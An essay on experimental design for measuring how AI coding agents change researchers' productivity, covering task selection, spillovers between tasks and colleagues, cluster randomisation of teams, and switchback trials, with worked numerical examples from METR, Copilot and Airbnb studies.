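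An outside reanalysis gives a rough idea of how much the missing tasks might matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI cut the time by 6% across all tasks, with a cut of 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those that gained most, the overall figure would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to lean towards a large effect, and analysing the tasks in a trial can't show what happened on tasks that never entered it. The gap between 5% and 12% is still consistent with METR's explanation.

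METR also listed problems it judged less severe. Developers were less likely to finish tasks when AI was withheld, and one finished none of those tasks. The quality of some developers' work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. For a lab, this last problem deserves more attention than METR gave it, since it involves two tasks affecting each other.

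### Working on one task while an agent does another

Suppose a task takes Ines 120 minutes by hand. With an agent, it takes 30 minutes of her attention and 60 minutes of waiting. If she sits and waits, the task takes 90 minutes, a saving of 25%. If she does other work during that hour, the task takes only 30 minutes of her time, a saving of 75%. A trial could report either figure, depending on whether Ines includes the waiting time on her time sheet.

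Now suppose she fills the hour with a withheld task, and checking on the agent breaks her concentration so often that this task takes 140 minutes instead of 120. She records 30 minutes for the treated task and 140 for the withheld one, an apparent saving of 79%. But the treated task also added 20 minutes to the withheld one, so it took 50 minutes of her time, and the true saving is 58% of the 120 minutes. The no-interference assumption fails here even though only one person is involved.

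When only some of a person's tasks allow AI, an experiment can also miss what agents could do for someone who used them all the time. One of the 16 developers in the first trial maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He worked on one task at a time, but later thought it would have been more promising to write detailed instructions for his nine AI-allowed tasks, run an agent on each at once, and move between them as they needed help. Randomly withholding AI from half of a person's tasks gives them fewer agents to run at once and less reason to learn how to manage them.

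One researcher's tasks can affect each other, much as researchers in a small lab can. A trial that randomises tasks estimates the direct effect of AI on a task when about half of the researcher's other tasks have it. The total effect of going from no tasks with AI to all of them can be quite different.

### Learning, shared code and the order of work

Ines might let an agent repair the data loader on Monday and learn from its explanation how the loader works. If her next task also involves the loader and is randomised to the condition without AI, she'll finish it sooner because of what she learned, which shrinks the gap between the conditions. Working by hand can also help with later tasks where AI is allowed. The jsdom maintainer made two changes to the project's URL parser by hand before doing two further tasks on the same parser with AI allowed, so he may have been better prepared to check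 the AI's work. However, he had maintained the project since 2012 and probably had little left to learn about it. A researcher new to a codebase would learn much more from each task.

Becker and colleagues point out that the gap can also grow if people's unaided skills fade, because they then work worse without AI. In a trial that randomises tasks, everyone does about half of their work without AI. This practice limits the decline in skills during the trial but can't undo one that began earlier.

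Code carries over between tasks more directly. One of the jsdom maintainer's treated tasks was to find out why a single test sometimes took more than 70 seconds, and it led to five sets of changes. If those changes saved him time, they would also have done so on his later withheld tasks. Another job, adding basic support for a type of graphics, was split into two parts, with AI allowed for only one.

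Suppose an agent's repair to a test suite saves 20 minutes on every later task, and using AI on a task saves another 30. After the repair, a task that would have taken 120 minutes with no AI anywhere takes 100 minutes if AI is withheld from that task and 70 if AI is used. The trial would measure a saving of 30 minutes, but the full saving is 50.

METR tried to limit such effects by recruiting developers who had a list of "relatively independent" tasks. Such tasks are easier to find in a mature open-source project with a long backlog of small bugs than in AI research, where someone typically writes a training script, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. The separation between people wasn't complete either, since two of the 16 developers worked on the same repository, which supplied 39 of the 246 tasks, and the developers dropped three other tasks because somebody else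 had already done them.

The order of tasks can also matter, because METR let developers choose it after the tasks were randomly assigned. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, argues that this breaks the no-interference assumption. A developer gets faster with a new tool after using it several times, and slower after several tasks in a row, so the time for one task depends on what came before it. In his view, the trial's design can't give a precise estimate of the speed-up.

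This objection is partly overstated, because tiredness that slows down treated and withheld tasks equally adds noise to the comparison but doesn't bias it. Bias arises when the coin flips affect the order in which a researcher does her tasks. If Ines does her withheld tasks first, while she is fresh, AI looks less useful than it is. If she leaves them until Friday evening, when she is tired, AI looks more useful than it is. This is interference, because when she does any one task depends on the coin flips for all the others.

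Becker and colleagues found about the same slowdown when they left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI, so unfamiliarity with the tool probably didn't cause it. No developer reported ordering tasks by condition, but METR couldn't rule it out. METR had written in its recruitment notice that it would slightly randomise the order of tasks, which would have dealt with the problem, but it dropped this step before the work began.

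The trial could not have detected any spillover from AI-written code lengthening the review queue for everybody. Developers counted only the time they were actively working, so a three-day wait for a reviewer counted as zero.

### Interference is not selection

Selection, which leaves tasks out of the trial, and interference both come from mixing conditions within one person's work, but either can occur without the other. If Ines had to enter and finish every task she was given, there would be no selection, but she could still build on an agent's code in a task where AI was withheld. If she entered only one task, no other task in the trial could affect it, but she could still choose one that suited her.

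A lab therefore needs different remedies for selection, such as a researcher keeping her hardest tasks out of the trial, and for spillovers through shared code. Higher pay or a rule that every task must enter the draw would reduce selection, but the lab would also need to separate the code to deal with the spillovers.

Abandoned tasks can involve both selection after the draw and spillovers between tasks. Suppose Ines has four withheld tasks that take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours by hand, and four treated tasks that would take the same times by hand but take half as long with AI. The averages are 4 hours and 2 hours, so the estimate that AI doubles her speed is correct. If she gives up on the ten-hour withheld task and it is left out, the withheld average falls to 2 hours and AI appears to make no difference. But she may have given up only because she had treated tasks to do instead. If AI had been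 unavailable for every task, she might have spent the ten hours.

In the first METR trial, developers failed to complete only seven tasks on which AI was banned and six on which it was allowed, and the slowdown was still 21% among developers who had completed everything. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because the work turned out to be too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed these and found no sign that the ban on AI was the reason. By late 2025, after developers had come to rely on agents, METR could no longer be as confident that the ban wasn't causing developers to drop tasks.

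### What changes when people are randomised

If the lottery gives Ines AI for three months and withholds it from Paul, neither has to switch between working with and without AI. Ines can run several agents at once, reuse their code and learn from their explanations, and all of this correctly counts as part of AI's effect on her work. Paul has no tasks on which AI is allowed, so he can't pass off forbidden use as permitted use. The lab can also cut off his account, which is easier than trusting him to switch AI off for every second task. The first METR trial had to trust its developers in this way, and they mostly complied. In 54 labelled screen recordings of tasks where AI was withheld, METR found three uses of AI, at least one of them apparently accidental. But it also had to remove one developer for widespread cheating.

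METR considered replacing its own design with this one. It expected that randomising people instead of tasks would reduce some of the selection of tasks, since a developer who has AI for everything has no reason to hold any tasks back. It also expected worse selection in who joined, because participants would risk losing AI for all of their work instead of half. The trial would also have less power to detect an effect, which follows from the formulas above.

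The loss of precision is serious even in very large trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave a random subset of their developers an assistant that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, access increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. A lab with 400 researchers and equally noisy data would have an interval extending about 70 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

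People who lose access to an AI account can still use AI elsewhere. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of the control group used AI anyway in an individually randomised trial on an online task. There was direct evidence for 6%, and another 7% left the page, after which their word count suddenly jumped. Those participants only had to open another browser tab. A researcher working in a lab for months would have many more opportunities, and colleagues who are allowed to use AI.

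### Colleagues on opposite sides

Randomising individual researchers does not stop spillovers between them. Paul still downloads Ines's repaired data loader, waits in the same queue for chips and gets comments from reviewers who use AI. It also usually puts researchers with and without AI in the same team, where they are in close contact.

The same problem arises among co-authors. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), an observational study of social and behavioural scientists, notes that a researcher who doesn't use AI may receive AI-polished drafts from a co-author, or gain because the team coordinates faster. To see how much this mattered, the study repeated its analysis after excluding comparison researchers who had written papers with an AI user. The check is sensible, but people without such co-authors also differ from other researchers in other ways, so the study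 treats the result as suggestive. A lab could use its code and messaging records to run the same check, though it might find hardly anyone who never works with a treated colleague.

Paul may also ask Ines for more help because he has lost AI. Suppose he would finish 10 experiments a month on his own and she would finish 15 with AI. He now brings her the errors he used to take to an agent. Her answers let him finish one more experiment, but the interruptions mean she finishes half an experiment less. The gap between them shrinks from 5 experiments to 3.5, although AI is as useful to its user as before. If both had AI, Paul would ask his agent instead of interrupting Ines, and if neither had it, she would have no quick answers to pass on.

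The lab can record who asks whom for help and for how long, so it can at least tell whether researchers without AI ask more than they did before the trial.

### Effort when everybody knows who has AI

There is no placebo for a coding agent, so Paul knows that Ines has one and he doesn't. He may become discouraged and work less hard, which researchers call resentful demoralisation. If his output falls from 10 experiments to 9, the gap with Ines grows from 5 to 6, which makes AI look more useful than it is. He might instead work late to keep up with her, which would shrink the gap.

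Whether this is a spillover depends on why Paul is gloomy. If he would be just as gloomy in a lab where nobody had AI, the cause is his own lack of it. If he is gloomy because Ines has AI and he doesn't, her assignment has changed his output even though no AI-produced work reached him. Separating their code and queues would not prevent this kind of spillover.

How the lab runs the lottery could matter too. In *Assignment Procedure Biases in Randomised Policy Experiments*, Aldashev, Kirchsteiger and Sebald (2017) argued that people tend to repay good treatment with good and bad with bad, so those who feel favoured put in extra effort and those who feel badly treated become discouraged. If Paul suspects that his manager chose who would lose AI, he may resent the manager. In their model, an open and credible lottery reduces the resulting bias but does not remove it. The work is theoretical and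 doesn't show how large the effect would be among AI researchers, whose careers may depend on the output that the trial measures.

Randomising single tasks avoids most of the resentment between colleagues, because everyone gets AI for some of their work. But people can still behave differently because they know they are in a trial. Several developers in METR's first trial said taking part sometimes led them to use AI where it wasn't productive. The jsdom maintainer found he was less easily distracted than usual because METR was recording his screen. This applied to tasks with and without AI, but it may have made more difference to those without, because he never had to wait for an AI to finish working.

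### Microsoft's Copilot and the habits of a team

Even if researchers without AI gained nothing from their colleagues' access, randomising individuals could miss gains that depend on several people having AI. The largest relevant trial is from ordinary office work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, meeting and document software. The firms kept to the assignment for six months. Licences were scarce, and the median worker had only one close colleague with access.

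Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from an average of 11.7 hours before the trial, but replied to about as many conversations as before. Many people rarely used Copilot, and some in the control group got licences anyway, so the researchers also estimated the effect on people who became regular users (using it in at least half of the weeks) because they had access. Their time on email fell by 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. This estimate assumes that access had no effect on people who used Copilot less often, so it is probably somewhat too high.

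Time in meetings did not change significantly, although meetings were where people used Copilot most. Workers did not take charge of significantly more documents either. Dillon and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that anyone can answer email differently without asking permission, but a shorter meeting needs the agreement of everyone in it. They also consider whether people used the time AI saved in meetings to do more in them, but think this is less likely because the mix of meetings barely changed.

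Access to Copilot made the biggest difference to documents that several people had worked on, which doesn't fit neatly with the other results. Regular users finished these documents about 25% sooner. Copilot may have helped them keep up with their colleagues' edits, which a person can do alone even when the work is shared.

If coordination were the obstacle, workers with more colleagues on Copilot should have changed their habits more. The researchers compared workers with an above-median share of close colleagues on Copilot with those below the median, and found no significant differences in Copilot's effects. This is weak evidence against the coordination explanation, because even in the group with more access, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, and the trial had not randomised how many colleagues would have it. No team in the comparison was close to having Copilot for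 everyone, so the trial could not show what happens when a whole team reorganises around AI.

In a withholding experiment, unlike in Dillon and colleagues' trial, most of Paul's colleagues would have AI and would already have changed how they work together. They may have replaced a weekly meeting with summaries that their agents write and read, which Paul would have to read without AI. The lab would therefore measure what one person loses without AI in a team that works in the new way. That loss may not equal the gain that the trial measured, which was for one person given AI in a team that still worked in the old way.

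### When each unit is defensible

Randomising single tasks makes sense when the tasks are short, start from separate code and don't build on one another. The researcher should list the tasks before they are randomised, do them one at a time in a random order, and finish them all. If several tasks concern the same part of the code, the lab can assign them as a group. It should measure both the researcher's active time and the time from start to finish. Short, intensive trials with higher pay, which METR is considering, would make these rules easier to accept. This design estimates how much AI helps with bounded pieces of work. A lab could use that estimate to decide which kinds of task to give to agents, but it is of little use for judging how much AI helps a researcher who runs ten agents all day.

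Answering that last question requires randomising individual researchers for long enough that they organise their work around having or not having AI. The comparison is most trustworthy when participants work on separate projects, with their own code and their own allowance of chips, and seldom ask one another for help. Researchers at different universities come closer to this than members of one lab. Randomising within a lab is still defensible if the decision is whether to give one more or one fewer person access, because the direct effect at the current treated share is then the right quantity. The lab needs several hundred participants or good records of their earlier output, and it should carry out the random assignment openly.

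Randomising single tasks or individual researchers doesn't suit a team of eight who edit the same training code every day. The tasks and the people are too interdependent for the lab to assign separately, but it can still give the whole team the same condition.

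## Can randomising whole teams or projects contain the spillovers?

A lab can give AI to everyone in one team and withhold it from everyone in another. Teammates are then in the same condition, so a comparison of the two teams includes the effects of the answers, interruptions and swapped tasks that pass between them. A group assigned together is called a cluster. Randomising clusters can't contain spillovers that travel across the whole lab, such as those from shared infrastructure, and it leaves far fewer units to randomise.

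### Matching the unit to the spillovers

Trials can limit spillovers by randomising units large enough that people mostly affect others in the same unit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Gipiškis and colleagues, advises trialists to align the unit of randomisation with the "interference structure", the pattern of who affects whom. In one of its examples, an employee with AI shares AI-generated templates with teammates who don't have AI, which improves their work and shrinks the measured effect. It also warns that randomising teammates individually can make a result look more precise than it is.

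This advice is easy to miss because it appears only in the main text and in an appendix on threats to validity. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest using their 33 numbered guidelines as a checklist that prompts a decision about the unit of randomisation, but none of the 33 covers that decision. Guideline 13 covers tracking who actually used AI, and guideline 5 covers reporting how similar the members of a cluster are. A lab could follow the whole checklist and still put Ines and Paul, who share a codebase, in different conditions.

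*Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023) notes that trials using clusters commonly assume partial interference, meaning no spillovers between clusters. No grouping of researchers in a frontier lab would meet that assumption, but clustering can still be useful. In *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014), Dean Eckles, Brian Karrer and Johan Ugander proved that, under certain conditions, assigning connected people together reduces bias even if anyone in the network might affect anyone else. In their simulations, the reductions were substantial.

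### What a team trial still misses

In the invented lab where AI's total effect was 5 experiments a month, 3 came from a researcher's own access and 2 from everyone else's. Suppose that 1 of those 2 comes from the researcher's own team and 1 from the rest of the lab:

$$\text{output} = 10 + 3 \times (\text{own access}) + 1 \times (\text{treated share of own team}) + 1 \times (\text{treated share of the rest of the lab})$$

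The lab can treat half of its researchers by drawing individuals or by drawing whole teams:

| | Individuals randomised | Whole teams randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Treated researchers' output | 14 | 14.5 |
| Withheld researchers' output | 11 | 10.5 |
| **Measured gap** | **3** | **4** |
| Total effect | 5 | 5 |

When the lab randomises whole teams, researchers with AI get the full benefit of having teammates with AI, and researchers without AI get none of it, so the gap between them grows from 3 experiments to 4. Both groups still gain half an experiment from the rest of the lab, where about half the people have AI. That gain cancels out in the comparison, so the trial misses the one experiment of the total effect that comes from lab-wide code and infrastructure. The measured speed-up is 14.5/10.5, or 1.38, compared with 1.27 when the lab randomises individuals and a true speed-up of 1.5.

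The same reasoning works for any set of clusters if spillovers simply add up. Let $b_{ij}$ be the change in researcher $i$'s output when colleague $j$ gets AI, and let $C(i)$ be $i$'s cluster. If a separate coin flip decides each cluster's condition, then on average

$$\text{gap} - \text{total effect} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j \notin C(i)} b_{ij}$$

The bias is the average spillover that reaches a researcher from outside their cluster, with the sign reversed. It is therefore smaller when clusters contain more of the spillover.

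But larger clusters don't always bring the estimate closer to the total effect. Suppose AI adds 1 experiment through teammates' help, as before, but AI use in the rest of the lab now subtracts 1 by lengthening the queue for chips. The total effect is 3. Randomising individuals also gives an estimate of 3, because the two spillovers cancel. Randomising teams gives 4, because it captures the help but not the queue. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) proved for a similar additive model that clustering reduces the bias whether spillovers reinforce the direct effect or work against it. But they warn that many of their theoretical results don't apply to treatments that raise demand in some places and lower it in others, and AI in a lab could easily have such mixed effects.

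A lab can deal with this problem by giving each team a fixed allowance of chips during the trial. A treated team's extra experiments then delay only its own members, and the trial correctly counts that delay against AI. Randomising whole teams also makes some stricter forms of withholding more practical. Paul could hardly maintain his own branch of the code alone, but a withheld team of eight might manage it for a few months. The branch would still miss repairs that other teams made by hand.

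Assigning whole teams also captures changes that need everyone's agreement, such as the shorter meetings that Dillon and colleagues looked for and did not find. A team can agree to replace its weekly meeting with summaries written by agents when everybody has AI, and bring the meeting back if it loses AI. Teams need time to make either change, so a trial of a few weeks would miss much of the effect.

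### Teams, codebases and pipelines

A team on the organisation chart is the easiest cluster to use. The lab already has a list of members, and one manager can enforce the rules. But the people who affect Paul most may not be on that list. He may spend his days on code that another team maintains, or depend on a training pipeline that four teams share. A lab could draw clusters around any of these connections:

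| Members of a cluster | Spillovers mostly contained | Spillovers that still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Sit together and report to one manager | Quick answers, swapped tasks, changes to meetings | Code and reviews from other teams |
| Edit, review and run the same code | Bug fixes, bugs, upkeep, delays in review | Advice from people on other codebases |
| Share a pipeline or an allowance of chips | Agents that watch runs, pipeline failures, queues | Ideas, and code used outside the pipeline |

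Lab-wide infrastructure and published results carry spillovers between clusters, whichever of the three kinds a lab uses. The kinds may overlap. A small project with its own repository, its own chips and people who sit together is a good cluster by every standard, so a lab with many such projects should randomise those.

Where the groupings disagree, the best choice depends on which spillover is largest. If a team's code is mostly separate but its members constantly help one another, the team is a good unit. If three teams edit the same training codebase every day, randomising them separately would let fixes and bugs pass between conditions, so the lab should assign all three to the same condition. Clusters based on a shared pipeline may be too large to be useful. If everyone in the lab trains models on the same pipeline, the whole lab is one cluster and there is no comparison group.

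### Building clusters from work records

A lab's systems record much of who works with whom. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013), by Ugander and colleagues, describes a way to use such connections, developed for experiments on large social networks. The method divides a network into groups of closely connected people and randomises the groups. This puts many more people in surroundings that resemble a network where everyone, or no one, gets the treatment.

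Suppose Paul works closely with nine colleagues. If the lab flips a coin for each person, the chance that all ten go without AI is $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. A lab of 240 people would usually have nobody in that position. If the lab instead flips a coin for each cluster, and the ten people belong to two clusters, the chance is 1 in 4.

To apply the method, a lab would begin with records from the months before the trial. Code changes, reviews and messages are the obvious ones, but logs of which files each training run loads may be more informative, because a fix in the data loader affects everyone who runs it, even people who have never edited the file or spoken to Ines. The lab should credit an agent's changes to the person who launched it.

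The next step is to turn the records into a single measure of how strongly two people are connected. One simple choice is

$$w_{ij} = a \times (\text{files shared}) + b \times (\text{reviews}) + c \times (\text{messages})$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between researchers $i$ and $j$. With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 0.25$, a pair with 20 shared files, 10 reviews and 40 messages has a link of $20 + 20 + 10 = 50$. Nobody knows the right values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, since no lab appears to have measured how much AI's effects travel by each route. The lab can try several sets of values and see which groups of people stay together under all of them.

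Before forming clusters, the lab should set aside files that nearly everyone uses. Otherwise the shared data loader alone would link all 240 researchers and obscure the links that distinguish one group from another. The files set aside will still carry AI's effects between clusters, so the lab should keep a list of them.

A clustering algorithm can then search for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) did this on a much larger scale for Airbnb, the home-rental platform, in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. They used records of which homes people looked at in the same search session to train a model that gave each listing a position in a 16-dimensional space, with listings that tended to appear in the same searches close together. An algorithm split the listings in two and kept splitting each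 part, stopping before any part had fewer than 20 listings. The researchers could use the resulting tree to form clusters of any minimum size. They set the minimum at 1,000 listings for one experiment and 250 for another, trying to keep competing listings together while leaving enough clusters to detect an effect.

The lab can check its own clusters by calculating how much of each person's total link strength is with people in the same cluster. Suppose Ines's link strengths add up to 200, with 120 for her team, 50 for the evaluation team and 30 for everyone else. Her team then contains 60% of her link strength. A cluster that joined the two teams would contain 85%, but merging teams in pairs across the lab would halve the number of clusters. These percentages are only a rough guide to bias, because a strong link may not carry much of AI's effect.

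Finally, the lab groups similar clusters before the draw, so that chance doesn't give AI to most of the fastest ones. Holtz and colleagues put their clusters into sets of eight with similar past bookings and numbers of listings, then randomised within each set. A lab could group its clusters by past output, team size and type of research. It should avoid pairing two clusters that work closely together, for the same reason that Sävje and colleagues advised against pairing people who affect each other. It must also settle the clusters before the draw, or managers could change them to suit the result.

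The choice of records matters more than the choice of algorithm. Holtz and colleagues considered whether Airbnb hosts influence one another by watching what others do. Over a month, only 13.3% of hosts searched for specific dates in their own area, and only 21.3% viewed a listing there. Competition for the same guests was a more plausible route, so records of what guests saw were more useful than records of contact between hosts. Similarly, a lab worried about competition for chips should look at its job queue, because researchers can delay each other's work without ever exchanging a message.

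Recent records can also be misleading at a lab where people already ask agents their questions, as they seem to at OpenAI. If Paul has been doing this, his messages won't show which colleagues he'll turn to when he loses AI. Older records would help if the same people still work there.

### Researchers who belong to several projects

Suppose Mei spends three days a week on a project that has AI and two on a project that doesn't. The lab could let her use AI only on the first project, but she would still bring what she learned from her agent to the second. It could let her use AI on both, but then the project without AI would have a member using it two days a week. If the lab withheld AI from her entirely, the project with AI would have a member without it.

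Mental health trials have a similar problem with therapists. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* examined 234 articles and found that contamination came mainly from clinicians who had to treat patients in both conditions and from communication between people in different conditions. Typically, about one in eight people in the control group received the treatment under study. Common remedies included having each clinician provide only one type of treatment and separating the groups in space or time.

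Mei could similarly work on only one of her projects until the trial ends. This solves the problem if the trial is short and the other project can manage without her, but a lab will not want to restrict its most sought-after experts in this way. They are also the people most likely to carry AI's effects from one project to another.

Merging Mei's two projects into one cluster would put all her work in the same arm without changing what she works on. This works if few people work on more than one project. If project A shares someone with B, B shares someone else with C, and so on, the merging continues until the whole lab is one cluster. A lab could instead merge only projects that share many people, and assign everyone else to the cluster where they spend most of their time. It should also record how many hours people work outside their assigned cluster, which gives some idea of how much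 spillover remains.

Dropping Mei from the analysis would stop her own output from blurring the comparison, but her advice and code would still reach both projects. If the lab leaves out people like her, it should decide whom to exclude before randomising, because excluding them afterwards could introduce a bias if AI changed who moved between projects.

Engineers who run the scheduler or the evaluation service serve every project. The lab can let all of them use AI throughout the trial or withhold it from all of them. If they keep AI, their improvements help teams with and without AI, so the difference between those teams leaves out that benefit. If they lose it, every team goes without the benefit during the trial. Either way, comparing teams can't measure what AI adds through infrastructure.

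Staff can also spread a treatment to other clusters without moving between them. *Contamination within trials of community-based public health interventions* reports interviews with managers, staff and parents involved in a British programme to prevent child obesity in children's centres. Staff at the centres that offered the programme posed the greatest risk of spreading it to the others. A lab should therefore brief teams with AI as carefully as teams without it, for example by asking them not to run agent jobs for friends on other teams.

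### Fewer units, less information

Researchers in the same team tend to have good and bad months together because they share a manager, a project and deadlines. Once the lab knows how one of them did, the others add less new information than strangers would. The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, measures this similarity. It is 0 if teammates' outputs are no more alike than those of people in different teams, and 1 if everyone in a team produces the same amount. For clusters of $m$ people, the variance of the estimated effect grows by a factor known as the design effect:

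$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If a lab has 240 researchers in 30 teams of 8 and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 7 \times 0.2 = 2.4$. Randomising whole teams then provides about as much information as individually randomising 100 researchers who do not affect one another.

Larger clusters contain more of the spillovers but make the estimate less precise, a trade-off that *Causal Inference under Network Interference Using a Mixture of Randomized Experiments* (2023) describes for networks in general. There might be less spillover between three large divisions than between 30 teams, but randomising only three divisions can't separate AI's effect from whatever else makes one division more productive than another. Precision alone is a poor reason to go back to randomising individuals, because in the invented lab that would give a more precise estimate of 3 when the total effect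 is 5.

### Does the unit change the answer in practice?

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, describes a Microsoft trial of Copilot that might have shown whether it matters if teams or individuals are randomised. The trial began in September 2022 with 1,746 of the company's developers. Microsoft assigned 616 of them individually and the other 1,130 in about 180 whole teams, which averaged 6.2 people. If Copilot affected users' teammates, the gap between developers with and without access might differ between those assigned individually and those assigned by team.

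Cui and colleagues accounted for the mixed assignment in their margins of error, but they did not publish separate estimates for people assigned individually and people assigned by team. They also don't say why Microsoft assigned some people individually. Some of its developers work alone and others in teams, so any difference between the two groups could come from the kind of work they do instead of from spillovers.

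Comparing the companies in the study is also inconclusive. At Accenture, a consulting firm that assigned 320 developers individually, using Copilot raised completed tasks by an estimated 18%. At an unnamed manufacturer that assigned whole teams, the estimate was 54%. Helpful spillovers within teams would produce this pattern, but the 36-point difference has a standard error of about 47 points. The companies also differed in other ways. Accenture offered training, while the manufacturer gave everyone access within weeks and randomised only which teams got it first.

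Microsoft's trial also shows how hard it is to keep AI from people who want it. It ended early, in April 2023, after developers in the control group heard more about such tools and asked for Copilot. Some teams wanted it because they were working on AI products. In an AI lab nearly every team could make that argument, and a manager has more reason to make it when a whole project loses AI than when a single researcher does.

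A cleaner test chooses at random which clusters to randomise as a whole and which to randomise unit by unit. Airbnb ran such a test of a higher guest fee in March 2019, with about 4.6 million listings grouped into clusters. In a random quarter of the clusters, it assigned each listing to a condition separately. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same condition. Any systematic difference between the two estimates of the fee's effect would therefore come from randomising by cluster rather than by listing.

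Both parts showed that higher fees reduced bookings, but the estimated loss was 19.76% smaller when whole clusters got the same fee. When each home was assigned a fee separately, a guest put off by one home's fee could book a cheaper home nearby. That booking counted as a loss for the treated home and a gain for the untreated one. If every home's fee had risen, the guest would have had fewer cheap alternatives. Holtz and colleagues describe the 19.76% as a minimum, because the clusters are imperfect and some treated and untreated homes still compete.

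Competition for chips would bias a lab's estimate in the same direction, and helpful code and advice would bias it the other way. A lab can't estimate the size of either bias from the Airbnb result, but the result shows that the unit of randomisation can change an estimate considerably even when the treatment and the market are the same.

In another experiment, Airbnb changed the algorithm that suggests prices to hosts. Holtz and colleagues estimated that spillovers accounted for 54% of the effect found by randomising individual listings. But even with 4.6 million listings, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero spillovers. Many hosts ignored the suggestions, which made the effect harder to detect. A lab with 30 teams has almost no chance of testing its choice of unit to randomise this way, so it will have to justify that choice with what it knows about how its people work.

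### Medicine's case against clusters

Medical researchers have debated for more than twenty years whether contamination justifies randomising groups. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, argued that trials should usually randomise individuals and recruit more of them to offset contamination. His main example was a trial of counselling for adults at high risk of heart disease. To detect a fall in smoking from 50% to 41%, the trial needed 2,000 people because it randomised clusters, whereas randomising individuals would have required 1,282. With 2,000 people randomised individually, it could have detected a fall of 7 points instead of 9, enough to allow for 20% of the control group picking up the counselling. Torgerson calculated that contamination must reach about 30% before an individually randomised trial needs twice as many people as it would without contamination.

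Later work has mostly supported his caution. Magill, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Addressing treatment contamination in the design and analysis of trials*, predicted that randomising clusters would be better only when contamination is high, clusters are small and their members are not too similar. *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* found in simulations that cluster trials can be at least as biased as individually randomised ones, depending on when and how contamination happens. In most situations, randomising individuals also gave a better chance of detecting an effect. In trials that used both cluster and individual assignment, the mental health review found little evidence that the size of the treatment effect differed between the two.

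These arguments carry less weight in an AI lab. A larger sample can show that a diluted treatment still works, but it can't recover the true size of the effect, which is needed to estimate how fast AI research is accelerating. A lab also has a limited number of researchers to include. Most importantly, the medical debate is about contamination. Trialists can measure contamination and correct for it, as recommended in the educational simulations, but that correction does not remove spillovers.

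Torgerson's other objection to clusters does apply. When people join a trial after learning their group's condition, the groups may attract different people. In the heart disease trial, the control group was more appealing, and nearly twice as many people joined it. Those who joined the counselling group were already less likely to smoke. In a lab, teams with AI would be more appealing, and ambitious researchers might ask to transfer to them. The lab should fix team membership before randomising and analyse everyone in their original team, even if they later move.

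Randomising clusters can also leave the trial arms unbalanced by chance. Torgerson cites a breast screening trial that randomised 87 medical practices with 50,000 women but still had a socioeconomic imbalance between its arms. The risk is greater for a lab with 30 teams, so it should group similar teams and randomise within each group.

Trialists can sometimes leave the choice of unit open until after a pilot. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes a trial of lessons and text messages about tooth-brushing that could have randomised either year groups or whole schools. Randomising year groups required fewer schools, but pupils could pass the messages on to friends in other years. The pilot randomised year groups, with the option of switching to whole schools. Similarly, a lab could run a pilot for a few weeks, track how much code, reviewing and advice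 passed between teams with and without AI, and then merge the teams that exchanged the most into larger units for the main trial.

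## Would switching AI off for everyone at set times avoid the problem?

If AI's effects spread through the whole lab, the lab can vary when it has AI instead of who has it. In a switchback experiment, each period is randomly assigned to have AI for everyone or for no one. Ines and Paul are then always in the same condition, which removes the spillovers that come from one having AI while the other doesn't. But if AI is off in June, the lab still has the code that an agent wrote in May. An effect of AI use that lasts into a later period without AI is called a carryover, and it can bias a switchback as badly as spillovers between people bias other trials.

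### What a switchback measures

A lab could flip a coin at the start of each month for a year, letting everyone use AI that month on heads and no one on tails. It would then subtract average output in the months without AI from average output in the months with it. In the invented lab where each researcher finishes 15 experiments if everyone has AI and 10 if no one does, the gap would be 5, which is the total effect, if no effects carried over from one month to the next. Randomising individuals in that lab gives a gap of only 3.

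The comparison also includes the full effect of harmful spillovers. All the extra experiments join the queue for chips when AI is on and none do when it is off, so the difference between the two periods includes the whole delay they cause. A manager also can't move Paul's scripts to a colleague with an agent during a month without AI, because nobody has one.

Switchbacks suit settings in which the two conditions would disturb each other if they ran at the same time. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), by Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, cites a study that used them to compare how well algorithms and people execute large trades in financial markets. The condition for each period is drawn at random because a fixed alternation could coincide with something else in the lab's calendar, such as a model release every second month.

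Chance can still distort the result when there are only twelve months to compare. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) treats other changes during the trial as a source of error separate from carryover. Assuming six months in each condition, if the lab borrows chips from its product division for one month and this lets everyone finish 3 more experiments, the gap between the monthly averages rises by half an experiment if AI was on that month and falls by the same amount if it was off.

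Switching AI off in one division disrupts less work than switching it off everywhere, but the other divisions still have AI. During its months without AI, the division still receives code and ideas from the others, and its experiments still compete with theirs for the same chips.

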